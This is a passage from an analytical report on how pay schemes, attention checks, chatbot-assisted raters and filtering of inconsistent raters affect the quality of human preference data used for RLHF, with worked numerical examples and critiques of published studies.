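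The form of payment did matter. Mason and Watts found that workers put in more effort under a quota, which paid only after they had finished a bundle of tasks, than under a piece rate. Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), compared three other schemes on a harder task, finding the small dips in a star's brightness caused by a passing planet. They paid workers per graph, per unit of time or per dip marked, and added simulated dips so that they knew some of the right answers. The schemes cost about the same, but accuracy and time spent differed significantly between them. Mao and colleagues conclude that a requester can use the payment scheme to trade quality for speed.

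Later work also qualified the finding about the amount of pay. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. They suggest that earlier studies found no effect partly because the tasks were so easy that people did them well even for low pay. Extra effort probably helps raters compare two long medical answers, but it may make no difference when they compare two nearly identical jokes.

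Effort can also change for reasons other than pay. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) reports an experiment in which 2,471 workers labeled images under different descriptions of the job. Average quality on the stricter of two measures was 0.68 when the job seemed meaningful, 0.65 when workers got no context, and 0.61 when they were told their work would be thrown away. The differences are modest, but the descriptions were assigned at random, so they can't be due to some workers being more careful than others.

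The idea that raters skip the items that pay worst per hour has less support. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid workers to draw boxes around every face in images with up to 14 faces. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose, and at a flat price per image, workers earn less per minute on crowded images. But paying more for images with more faces did not improve accuracy, so low pay may not have been the main cause. They also cite Horton and Chilton's finding that workers respond to price but not to how long a task takes. Some raters may weigh pay against time for each item, but it has not been shown that most do.

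Scale AI, a large supplier of preference data, built its business on contractors paid per task, including for RLHF, according to *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure* by the investor research firm Sacra. The newsletter The Tynan Files quotes a report that pay for some of these freelancers in the Philippines fell from $10 per task to less than 1 cent on certain projects. Other workers are paid by the hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes one who earned $15 an hour but spent 12 hours on unpaid training for every 36 paid hours, for an effective wage of $11.25 an hour. These accounts show that pay can be low or unpredictable, but they don't measure how pay affects raters' attention to preference pairs.

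### Fast raters supply more labels

The clearest effect of a piece rate is a matter of arithmetic. If a share c of raters is careless, everyone works the same number of hours, and careless raters work v times as fast, then their share of the labels is:

cv / (cv + 1 − c)

If 10% of raters are careless and work four times as fast, they produce 0.4/1.3, or 31%, of the data.

| Careless raters | Twice as fast | Four times as fast | Ten times as fast |
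|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |

A reward gap that should be 2 shrinks to about 1.2 when 31% of labels are chosen at random, and to about 1.7 when 10% are.

Even after filtering, careless raters can supply a disproportionate share of the labels. In the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, an index flagged 80 of the 100 careless raters and 45 careful ones. Of the 875 raters who remain, 20 (2.3%) are careless. If they work four times as fast as the careful raters, they supply 8.6% of the remaining labels. Estimates of how common carelessness is should therefore count labels as well as raters.

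Raters who work faster give the builder more evidence about their consistency, because they see more repeated tasks. If repeats make up 5% of all tasks, a careful rater who does 100 tasks sees five repeats, while a careless one who does 400 in the same time sees 20. The builder therefore has the most evidence about the raters who could do the most damage, but it helps only if the builder looks at it before the data go into training.

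The size of the speed advantage is an assumption. In Kupffer's experiment, people told to be careless took as long in total as the control group, but they could not earn more by finishing sooner and starting another task.

Capping the number of tasks per rater removes the imbalance. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) gave each participant 30 Reddit posts to label at $10 an hour. Their final dataset has 9,587 judgements from 321 people, or about 30 each, so the fastest 10% of raters supply about 10% of the labels. Raters may still have a reason to rush. If the payment is a fixed sum based on the expected time, someone who finishes in half that time earns twice as much per hour.

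### Effort goes to whatever is checked

When raters are paid per task, learning to recognize the checks pays well. If 5% of tasks are checks, and a rater spends two minutes on each check and 30 seconds on each of the other tasks, 50 cents per task comes to about $52 an hour.

Tosch and Berger (2014), in *SURVEYMAN*, quote a Mechanical Turk worker who rushes through badly paid surveys while "making sure to pass their attention checks" but claims to give more thought to surveys that pay fairly. This is one person's comment about surveys, so it shows that the strategy exists but not how common it is. Tosch and Berger also call attention checks ineffective because they are easy to recognize.

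Bonus pay does not always get workers to pass attention checks. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 workers mark errors in short hotel advertisements written by a language model. Each worker saw eight ordinary examples and two checks. One check was an advertisement for a hotel in Dubai that promised views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. All workers earned £8 an hour, and those who passed the checks got another £4.60 an hour, but only 24% passed.

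Schmidtová and colleagues report that workers often marked too much, and 32 of the 60 marked passages inspected contained no real error. Overmarking was worse for longer hotel descriptions, perhaps because workers who couldn't find a fact in the text assumed that the advertisement had invented it. Some of the 76% of workers may have been reading and trying hard, but doing the task badly. In an earlier round with a simpler question and a single obvious check, roughly two-thirds of the evaluators passed. Everyone in the later round could earn the bonus, so the study can't show whether it helped.

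Repeated pairs are harder to game than planted checks because a rater can recognize a repeat only at its second showing, after giving a first answer. But a rater who never read the pair can still match that answer by remembering or noting down which one they clicked. A rater who always picks the longer answer will match without remembering anything. In Clayton and colleagues' survey, nobody mentioned noticing the repeat, but those respondents had no financial incentive to match their earlier answers.

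Workers can also share information about the checks. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research in which workers flagged check questions that came up repeatedly. Suppose a builder has 50 checks and shows each rater ten of them at random. Ten raters who compare notes will together have seen about 89% of the checks. Sharing is less useful if the set of checks is large or frequently renewed, but that requires writing more checks.

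Another option is to make the checks visible. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested five ways to improve the face-labeling task, including bonuses and dividing the work into smaller parts. Only "visible gold" worked. In this method, workers answer questions with known answers and immediately see how accurate they were. The best version tested workers both before and during the job, gave warnings and bonuses based on their results, and improved accuracy by about 7.5% over a version without visible gold. The feedback taught people how to do the task while they worked, which a hidden check can't do. For preferences, visible gold suits only pairs with a clear right answer, because feedback on a matter of taste would teach raters to guess what the builder likes.

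### Removed raters and shared accounts

Detection also changes who remains in the pool. The filter described above leaves 875 raters, 20 of whom are careless. If it misses careless raters at random, a second round should reduce those 20 to about four. But if it missed them because they follow a rule that the index cannot detect, a second round will catch none of them.

Removed raters may also return with new accounts, which start with clean records. Suppose all 80 of the careless raters who were removed do this, while the 45 careful raters who were removed go elsewhere. The pool then has 100 careless raters out of 955, or 10.5%, slightly more than before the filtering. If half of the 80 return, the share is 6.6%.

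It is unclear how often this re-entry happens. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts for Outlier, the platform that Scale AI uses for AI training work. This is evidence that accounts change hands, which would make re-entry possible. But the buyers may be new to the platform, and they may work carefully.

Trading or sharing accounts undermines the indices, because they all treat one account as one person. Suppose two careful people share an account. Each matches their own earlier choice 90% of the time, but their tastes differ on 40% of pairs. When one of them judges a repeat of a pair that the other judged first, the two choices match only 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. If half of the repeats cross between them, the account's agreement rate is 74%. One person who lost concentration at random on 20% of items would score about the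 same.

When an account changes owners, its ratings could look like those of a single rater whose attention suddenly lapsed. A change-point test might correctly locate the change but lead analysts to mistake it for inattention.

### Raters who use a language model

A rater could also paste both answers into a chatbot and click whichever it recommends. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about machine-written responses. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen such responses. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had, perhaps because they had run more studies or become better at noticing. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

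The survey covers written answers, and researchers most often recognized machine-written text by its style or by an unusually fast response. Detection is harder for preference data because a click has no style, and although it may come too quickly, a rater can easily wait before submitting it.

Planted checks may also fail to catch workers who use language models. Two of the models that Schmidtová and colleagues tested, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed the check that three-quarters of the workers failed. AllMind's *Scale AI’s Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, a summary of a news report based on internal documents, describes widespread gibberish and AI-generated submissions from contractors between March 2023 and April 2024. Gibberish is easy to spot once someone reads it, but a model's choice between two answers may be sensible and therefore harder to spot.

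A rater who relies on a model would probably do well on most of the indices. The model responds to the content, so shuffling the sides prevents long runs of choices on the same side, unless the model is biased towards whichever answer comes first. It is likely to choose the same answer when a pair comes up again. If its choices are close to the majority's, the rater also gets a high reliability score.

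The damage comes from several raters using the same chatbot. Suppose five accounts, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, judge a pair. Three use the same chatbot and vote A, while the other two are people who judge for themselves and vote B. A method like Dawid and Skene's treats the five votes as independent and gives A an 80% chance of being right. But the three votes for A are one opinion, and counting them once lowers that chance to 20%. Unusually high agreement between particular accounts would be a warning sign, but only if those accounts have judged many of the same pairs.

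*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) proposes detecting machine annotators by how consistent they are when they repeat a task. One expert reader and three families of language models divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, with weeks or months in between. Shvets measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The expert's kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for labels. The models' kappa for labels was 0.50 to 0.85.

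Shvets concludes that an annotation whose labels are as stable as its boundaries looks as if a model produced it. The evidence is thin. The only human reader had invented the labels, and on one of the myths, one model showed nearly the same gap between boundary and label stability as the human did. Because the models also repeated the task almost immediately, Shvets relies on this gap rather than on the overall level of consistency. Preference pairs have no boundaries, so only the overall level can be measured for them.

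A very high match rate on repeated pairs is not suspicious by itself, and a perfect score is a reason to look at a rater's choices but does not prove that a machine made them. A careful rater with a true match rate of 90% has a 12% chance of matching on all 20 repeats. Over 60 repeats, that chance falls to 0.2%, but a rater whose true rate is 95% because their pairs were easy still has about a 5% chance.

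### Bonuses tied to repeated items

If raters respond to pay, a company could pay them for attention. Liu and colleagues study two kinds of contract that do this using repeated pairs. A binary contract pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing a test, such as matching on at least 16 of 20 repeats. A linear contract pays for each match.

The table compares two such contracts for 200 pairs, 20 of which are repeats. The amounts are averages, and the careful rater changes their mind on one repeat in ten.

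| Rater | Expected agreement | $100, plus $20 for at least 16 matches | $76, plus $2.40 per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | $119 | $119 |
| Skips half the items | 70% | $105 | $110 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | $100 | $100 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | $120 | $124 |

Both contracts pay the careful rater about $19 more than the coin flipper. But the binary contract gives a rater who reads nothing little reason to start reading half the items, because they would still usually miss the bonus. It also makes the careful rater's pay depend more on luck, since about 4% of the time that rater gets 15 or fewer matches and loses the whole $20.

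Luck matters in Liu and colleagues' model because it assumes that raters are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain $119 to an uncertain amount that averages $119. The company has to pay them extra to accept the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues compare what the company gains under each contract with an ideal in which it could observe attention directly. As the number of checks n increases, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to:

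- 1/√(I n log n) for the best binary contract
- 1/(I n) for the best linear contract

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about the rater's attention. Going from 20 checks to 80 divides the linear contract's gap by 4 but the binary contract's gap by only about 2.4. These rates are for large n, so we can't use them to tell which contract is better with 20 checks. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can close the gap at a faster rate than the linear one.

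The difference comes from how random the pay is. Under a linear contract, pay depends on the average result of n checks, and the variance of that average falls in proportion to 1/n. Under a binary contract, a rater aims just far enough above the cut-off to be fairly safe, and the remaining chance of missing the bonus falls more slowly. Frick and colleagues had earlier found that binary contracts are extremely efficient, with a gap that shrinks exponentially, but they assumed only a few levels of effort, such as "careful" and "careless". A real rater can read slightly less carefully, which is much harder to detect.

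For checks that agree with probability 1/2 + cη/2, the Fisher information is:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

With η = 0.9, a repeat has an I of about 1.33 if the rater changes their mind one time in ten (c = 0.8). An expert check has an I of about 0.026 if the rater and the expert both lean 70 to 30 on every pair (c = 0.16). With a linear contract, the company would need about 50 times as many expert checks as repeats to get equally close to the ideal.

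These results come from proofs and simulations, not from an experiment with paid raters. They assume that the checks are independent of each other, that careless answers are coin flips, and that the company knows enough about raters' preferences to predict how they will respond. If raters don't mind risk, the linear contract reaches the ideal with any number of checks.

Liu and colleagues assume the number of labels is fixed in advance, so their raters can save effort but cannot earn more by working faster. Their model also does not cover a rater who always picks the longer answer. In the table, this rater earns the most under both contracts and does the least work.

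A company could instead tie bonuses to agreement with other raters. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen in which a penalty for disagreeing with other workers was one of the two most effective schemes. It raised the average number of correct answers from 2.08 by almost 0.5. But those questions had correct answers. If raters were asked for their preferences, the same penalty would encourage them to guess what most people like and hide any taste that differs.

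### Hourly pay, bonuses and rejected work

Hourly pay removes the direct reward for speed, but it doesn't reward reading. A rater can click at random and then wait, so a long response time is weaker evidence of attention under hourly pay than under a piece rate. In their experiment, Mao and colleagues ended a worker's session after three minutes of inactivity to stop people from earning money while idle. Hettiachchi and colleagues add that companies that pay by the hour may still set quotas, which bring back the pressure to hurry.

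Hourly pay may also cost more per label. Mao and colleagues cite a study of a company that installs car windshields, where productivity rose by 44% after a switch from hourly pay to piece rates. The company also had a policy that discouraged bad work. A piece rate is safest when bad work is easy to trace to the person who did it, which is difficult with preference labels.

Companies can also threaten not to pay for careless work. Whether this deters anyone depends on the index. At 50 cents per pair, suppose the company rejects all the work of every flagged rater. With 95% specificity, a careful rater earns an average of 0.95 × $15 = $14.25 an hour. With 80% sensitivity, a rater who works four times as fast without reading earns 0.2 × $60 = $12. Carelessness no longer pays, but only just. For a careless rater who works v times as fast, the threat works only if:

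sensitivity > 1 − specificity/v

For v = 4, the detection rate must be about 76% to keep a careless rater from earning more than a careful one. Even–odd consistency detected only 53% of partly careless people in the first conscript experiment. At that rate, the careless rater would still earn $28 an hour, twice as much as the careful one.

Rejection also harms careful raters who are wrongly flagged more than it harms careless ones. If each of the 1,000 raters has done 200 pairs, a careful rater has worked for 6 hours and 40 minutes and a careless one for 1 hour and 40 minutes. Rejecting all the flagged work takes $100 from each flagged rater, but the 45 careful raters lose their pay for 300 hours of work, while the 80 careless ones lose it for only 133 hours. Careful raters therefore worked 69% of the unpaid hours, even though most of the flagged raters are careless.

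Workers whose tasks are rejected can also lose future work. Schmidtová and colleagues, for example, recruited only people with approval rates above 90%, so a worker with too many rejections could not have taken part.

Rejecting submissions is common. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen machine-written responses, 17 had rejected submissions and 7 had withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn against penalizing workers based on unreliable signals, and most of the signals in the survey were matters of judgement, such as a text sounding like AI.

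A base rate with a bonus is milder because a wrongly flagged worker still gets some pay, but how much milder depends on the base rate. In the hotel study, workers needed the bonus to reach the UK living wage of £12.60 an hour. A careful worker who failed the checks earned 37% less than that wage.

Builders can avoid most of the unfairness by paying flagged raters for their completed work, while leaving their labels out of training and offering them no new tasks. In the pool of 1,000, this would mean paying $12,500 of a total bill of $100,000 for unused labels. Paying them anyway gives careless raters less to fear, so this approach works best when the builder computes the indices after the first few dozen tasks, warns raters whose results look odd, and lets them continue only if their results improve.

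## Whether an inconsistent rater is inattentive, and what filtering changes

Paying flagged raters makes a wrong flag less unfair to them, but leaving out their labels still changes the data. A builder who drops a rater for self-contradiction is assuming that inattention caused it. That conclusion follows only if three things are true:

1. The rater judged the same thing both times, under the same conditions.
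2. The rater had a preference to report.
3. The preference was firm enough for an attentive person to report it the same way twice.

Any of these can fail for someone who reads every word.

### How attentive raters come to contradict themselves

An inconsistent rater may have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea of non-attitudes to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers months earlier. Many seemed to have no view, and later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers is often easier than answering a political question, so the problem is probably smaller when one answer is clearly better.

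A rater may also form a preference only when asked for one. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often do this, using whatever considerations come to mind. A rater who thinks first about drug safety would choose the longer answer about ibuprofen, but might choose the shorter one on a day when brevity seems more important.

Raters with constant standards can still contradict themselves when two responses are close in quality. If a pair with a reward gap of 0.5 is shown twice, an attentive rater is expected to make the same choice 53% of the time, compared with 51% for a rater who has an independent 70% chance of paying attention at each showing. At a gap of 4, the figures are 96% and 73%, so only pairs with a clear difference help distinguish the two raters.

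Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long stretches of stressful or distressing work may change what raters prefer. If the reward of each answer depends on the rater's state s, the choices in the dataset reflect an average over states:

P(A beats B) = average over s of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A(s) − r_B(s))))

Suppose rested raters choose a measured reply to an upset user 70% of the time, and distressed raters choose it 40% of the time. If each state supplies half the labels, the measured reply wins 55% of comparisons, and its reward advantage falls from 0.85 with rested raters alone to 0.20. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't correct this.

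This remains a hypothesis. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and there is less about people who compare answers. Datasets also rarely record what raters worked on beforehand.

The order of the items or the design of the page can change a judgement. A mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one or beside worse ones on the same screen.

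The table lists observations that would help to separate each explanation from inattention.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| No opinion | The rater can say what the two answers contained, and chooses "no preference" when the page offers it |
| Preference formed on the spot | The rater is consistent about single qualities, such as accuracy, but not about which answer is better overall |
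| Close call | The rater is consistent on clear pairs and inconsistent only on close ones |
| Change of state | Raters who have done the same kind of work shift in the same direction |
| Order or design | Randomly changing the preceding item or the neighbouring answers shifts most raters' scores in the same direction |

Guessing moves how often a rater picks a given answer towards 50%, but not past it. If tired raters begin to prefer the answer they used to reject, they are not just guessing, although they might have switched to an easy rule such as picking the shorter answer.

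Consistency doesn't prove that a measurement is good, either. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "comforting". Both would rate repeated items consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check can reveal this difference in interpretation.

### Forty-four identical repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to distinguish some of these explanations using existing data. With their embedding search and 15-point threshold, they found conflicting scores in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35.

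They classified each case by its content, the quality of the answer, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. A "measurement artifact" is a score that suggests the rater was confused or failed to read.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Formed on the spot | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
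| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Political or moral questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One person wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of any preference that would produce such scores. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. They classify this as a preference formed on the spot, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

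These 44 cases show that large contradictions occur, but they can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for inconsistency and don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The classes also depend partly on the content, so the pattern in the table partly follows from how the classes are defined. If a greeting gives nobody a reason for a preference, any large conflict about a greeting will count as a non-attitude.

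The classification can also miss inattention. It identifies a failure to read where the answer was obviously broken, as when a chatbot repeated the user's message and received scores of 47 and 1. Someone who moved the slider without reading could also give a good greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, but those ratings would be classified as a non-attitude.

Some of the repeats may have been scored on the same occasion. Kirk and colleagues report that after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model together, and the model may sometimes have written the same answer twice. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanked the chatbot and gave 100 and 50 to identical replies about "better investing your money". It seems more likely that the user saw two copies on one screen than that the same exchange happened twice. The user may have thought that one answer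 had to win, in which case the difference in scores would be an effect of the page's design. Comparing the turns in which the two scores were given would show whether the replies appeared together.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The higher figure probably comes from a larger pool of pairs. One of their robustness checks, at the same similarity threshold, lists 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 55% conflict. Based on the dataset's totals, the opening turns should contain about 42,000 to 44,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The larger pool may therefore consist mostly of these pairs, where the task asked people to give different scores to different models' answers.

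### Expected differences counted as inconsistencies

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 673 pairs of scores separately for equivalent prompts and for those where one should have been rated more harmful:

| | Consistent | Marginal | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent prompts (281) | 199 | 35 | 47 |
| Prompts expected to differ (392) | 106 | 255 | 31 |

The main text and the appendix define these classes differently for prompts expected to differ. In the main text, "marginal" means a difference of 16 to 30 points in the expected direction. That would put at least 368 of the 673 pairs more than 15 points apart, which is impossible if only 240 pairs differ by 15 points or more. In the appendix, "marginal" means a difference of 15 points or less, and "consistent" means the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. This gives 35 + 47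 + 106 + 31 = 219 pairs more than 15 points apart. The other 21 of the 240 pairs could be exactly 15 points apart, so the appendix is probably right.

If so, 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" (44%) are cases in which the rater did what the researchers expected. The remaining evidence of inconsistency is 82 conflicts between equivalent prompts and 31 scores in the wrong direction, which together make up 17% of the 673 pairs, about half the published 36%.

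Some of the 82 may also be reasonable. In one pair judged equivalent, both prompts are requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Raters as a group scored the first version 15 points higher, perhaps because it mentions ignoring alarms while the second mentions maximizing power, though one rater's scores of 100 and 0 are hard to defend. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent checks would make the results more convincing.

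### Their reply to the inattention explanation

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against attributing the inconsistencies to careless raters. They say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and perform well on unambiguous items, and vary with the wording and type of content.

The first point would be useful evidence, but they give no separate figures for raters who passed such checks and raters who failed them. Passing is also weak evidence that a rater was attentive, since most of the people Kupffer told to be careless still passed both of their checks.

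Attention can also depend on content, so the second point does not rule out inattention. People have little reason to concentrate on a greeting. Someone who skims a prompt about a reactor may notice "ignoring alarms" and miss an equally dangerous phrase that sounds more technical, so sensitivity to wording could result from skimming.

Other results support their case better. Raters' inconsistency ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratios. This is evidence against a small group of raters causing most of the inconsistency, but it is compatible with ordinary raters occasionally losing concentration.

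### Harm scores and the inconsistency ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms raters at the median inconsistency ratio. This ratio compares the variation in a rater's scores within a theme with the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with raters' average harm scores. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements.

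The way the ratio is calculated could produce this correlation even if the raters made no errors. The language models that assigned themes could leave a prompt without one, and mild prompts seem most likely to have been left out. But the random sets were drawn from all of a rater's scores, including those for prompts without a theme.

Suppose five prompts are mild and have no theme, while five others share a theme and have severities of 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. Three raters each apply a fixed cut-off without error, scoring a prompt 100 if its severity reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't.

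| Rater's cut-off | Scores within the theme | Average over all ten prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 100 100 100 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 0 100 100 100 | 30 | 1.29 |
| 80 | 0 0 0 0 100 | 10 | 2.00 |

The most permissive rater looks the least consistent, although none of the three ever contradicts themselves. It is unclear how much of the −0.65 comes from this effect. Comparing harm scores with raters' consistency on exact repeats could show this, but would require collecting new ratings.

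### How many labels filtering flips

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average scores by more than 13 points and flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Both figures seem too high for that filter. The difference between the average scores of the two halves of the raters is 13.2 points, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

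To label prompts, they repeatedly drew five raters from a pool and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with the full pool, using only the consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. Adding the two gives 28, or 18.7%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. That figure therefore seems to combine two opposite filters, one of which removes the most consistent raters.

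Even 17 flips may partly reflect chance, because a random half of the raters would also flip some labels. If the share of raters calling a prompt harmful varied evenly from 0% to 100% across the 150 prompts, a random half would flip about six. The number is probably higher in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues chose 64% of the prompts from the middle of the severity range. With twice as many prompts near an even split, a random half would flip about 12. These estimates assume that averaging over repeated draws removes most of the noise from using only five raters. A single random panel of five would disagree with the full pool on about 23 prompts.

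Ghafouri and colleagues report no such comparison, so filtering by consistency could have caused anywhere from a few to most of the 17 flips. If it caused most of them, that is evidence against pure guessing. In a large pool, random guesses pull a 60% majority towards 50% but rarely turn it into a minority. Raters whose removal reverses many majorities probably leaned in a particular direction, because of their opinions or a habit such as keeping the slider low.

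### A fast reader who stayed in the data

Before deciding whether to remove a suspicious rater, researchers can also measure how much that rater affects the results. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a study in which seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. For each pair, they chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. Agreement on the overall choice was 51.9%, barely above chance.

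One student was much faster than the others, taking a median of 108 seconds per pair. The two stories together averaged about 1,070 words, so even if the six choices took no time, this student would have had to read nearly 600 words a minute, well over twice a typical adult's speed. The fee was a fixed $100, which gave the student a reason to hurry. The researchers kept the student, who was an English major and professional reader, worked at a steady pace, and had little effect on the results. Removing this student changed the win rates by 0.2 to 1.9 points, while removing others changed them by up to 4.1.

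The last reason shows that the decision hardly affected the win rates, but it is weak evidence about attention. The models trained for step-by-step reasoning won 55.2% of the overall choices. If one of the seven students had flipped a coin every time, removing that student would have changed the figure by about 0.9 points, which is within the range observed for the fast reader.

The researchers also interpret the low agreement as a real difference in taste. For six of the seven students, the overall choice closely matched the choice on at least one quality, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83. Flipping a coin separately for each question would not produce this match, but picking a story at random and ticking it for all six questions would produce a kappa of 1. They also cite three pairs on which all seven students agreed. If all seven had flipped coins, they would have agreed on about one pair in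 60, and on three or more pairs about 7% of the time.

The best evidence that the group was reading is their 59.2% agreement on empathy. If everyone had guessed, that figure would almost certainly have been between 47% and 53%. Comparing the fast reader's choices on empathy with those of the other six would therefore be a more useful check than measuring that person's influence on the win rate. Repeating a few pairs would also help, and would test for fatigue, which three students reported. One of them thought it would have changed their choices.

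### Excluding, down-weighting or keeping flagged raters

Excluding flagged raters is simple, but it removes any real information in their labels along with their guesses. Down-weighting their labels keeps some of both. A builder can also keep every label at full weight and account for guessing when fitting the reward model. For a rater who attends to a share η of items, the probability of choosing A becomes η times the Bradley–Terry probability plus (1 − η)/2. This corrects the shrinking of reward gaps if the estimate of η is right and inattentive choices are equally likely to be A or B.

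Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better noise models are not enough because different causes of inconsistency require different treatment. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve the questions when people form preferences on the spot, and fix the page when it confuses people. This is sensible when the cause is identifiable, but their 44 cases show how hard it is to identify.

Excluding raters who have no preference also changes what the data measure. Suppose 10% of raters care about the difference between two answers and choose A 90% of the time, while the other 90% don't care and choose at random. With all raters included, A wins 54% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.16. With only the raters who care, the gap is 2.2. A developer could reasonably want either figure, but reporting the second as the preference of all raters would be misleading.

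Filtering can remove a viewpoint in a similar way. Suppose a pool has 50 strict and 50 permissive raters, and an index flags 20% of the strict raters and 60% of the permissive ones. On a borderline prompt, 70% of strict raters and 20% of permissive raters say "harmful", whether or not the index flagged them.

| Treatment of flagged raters | Share saying "harmful" |
|---|---|
| Keep all at full weight | 45% |
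| Give half weight | 48% |
| Exclude | 53% |
| Exclude, then restore equal weight to the strict and permissive groups | 45% |

Excluding these raters flips the majority label, even though none of the removed answers were careless. Restoring the balance between groups prevents this, but the builder has to know which group each rater belongs to. Demographic data may not be enough to tell, since Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits on their own explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm scores. A filtered pool could therefore keep the same mix of ages, incomes and political views and still lose many of its permissive raters.

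Ghafouri and colleagues do not answer whether any of these treatments improves a reward model. Huang and colleagues reweighted labels, and Cai and Li filtered only simulated users, so neither experiment shows the effect of removing labels from real people flagged for inconsistency.

### What a dataset builder should report

Readers can judge a filter only if they can see what it removed. A dataset's documentation should therefore include:

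- The index, the cut-off and whether the builder chose them before seeing their effect on the results.
- The number of raters removed and their share of the labels.
- The average scores or choices of removed and retained raters on the same items.
- The number of majority labels that changed, in which direction, and how many change when the builder removes the same number of raters at random.
- The main results with and without the filter.

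If the raters' consent and privacy allow it, the builder should also release the flagged labels with a marker instead of deleting them. Other researchers could then try a different cut-off or check whether the flagged raters had something in common.
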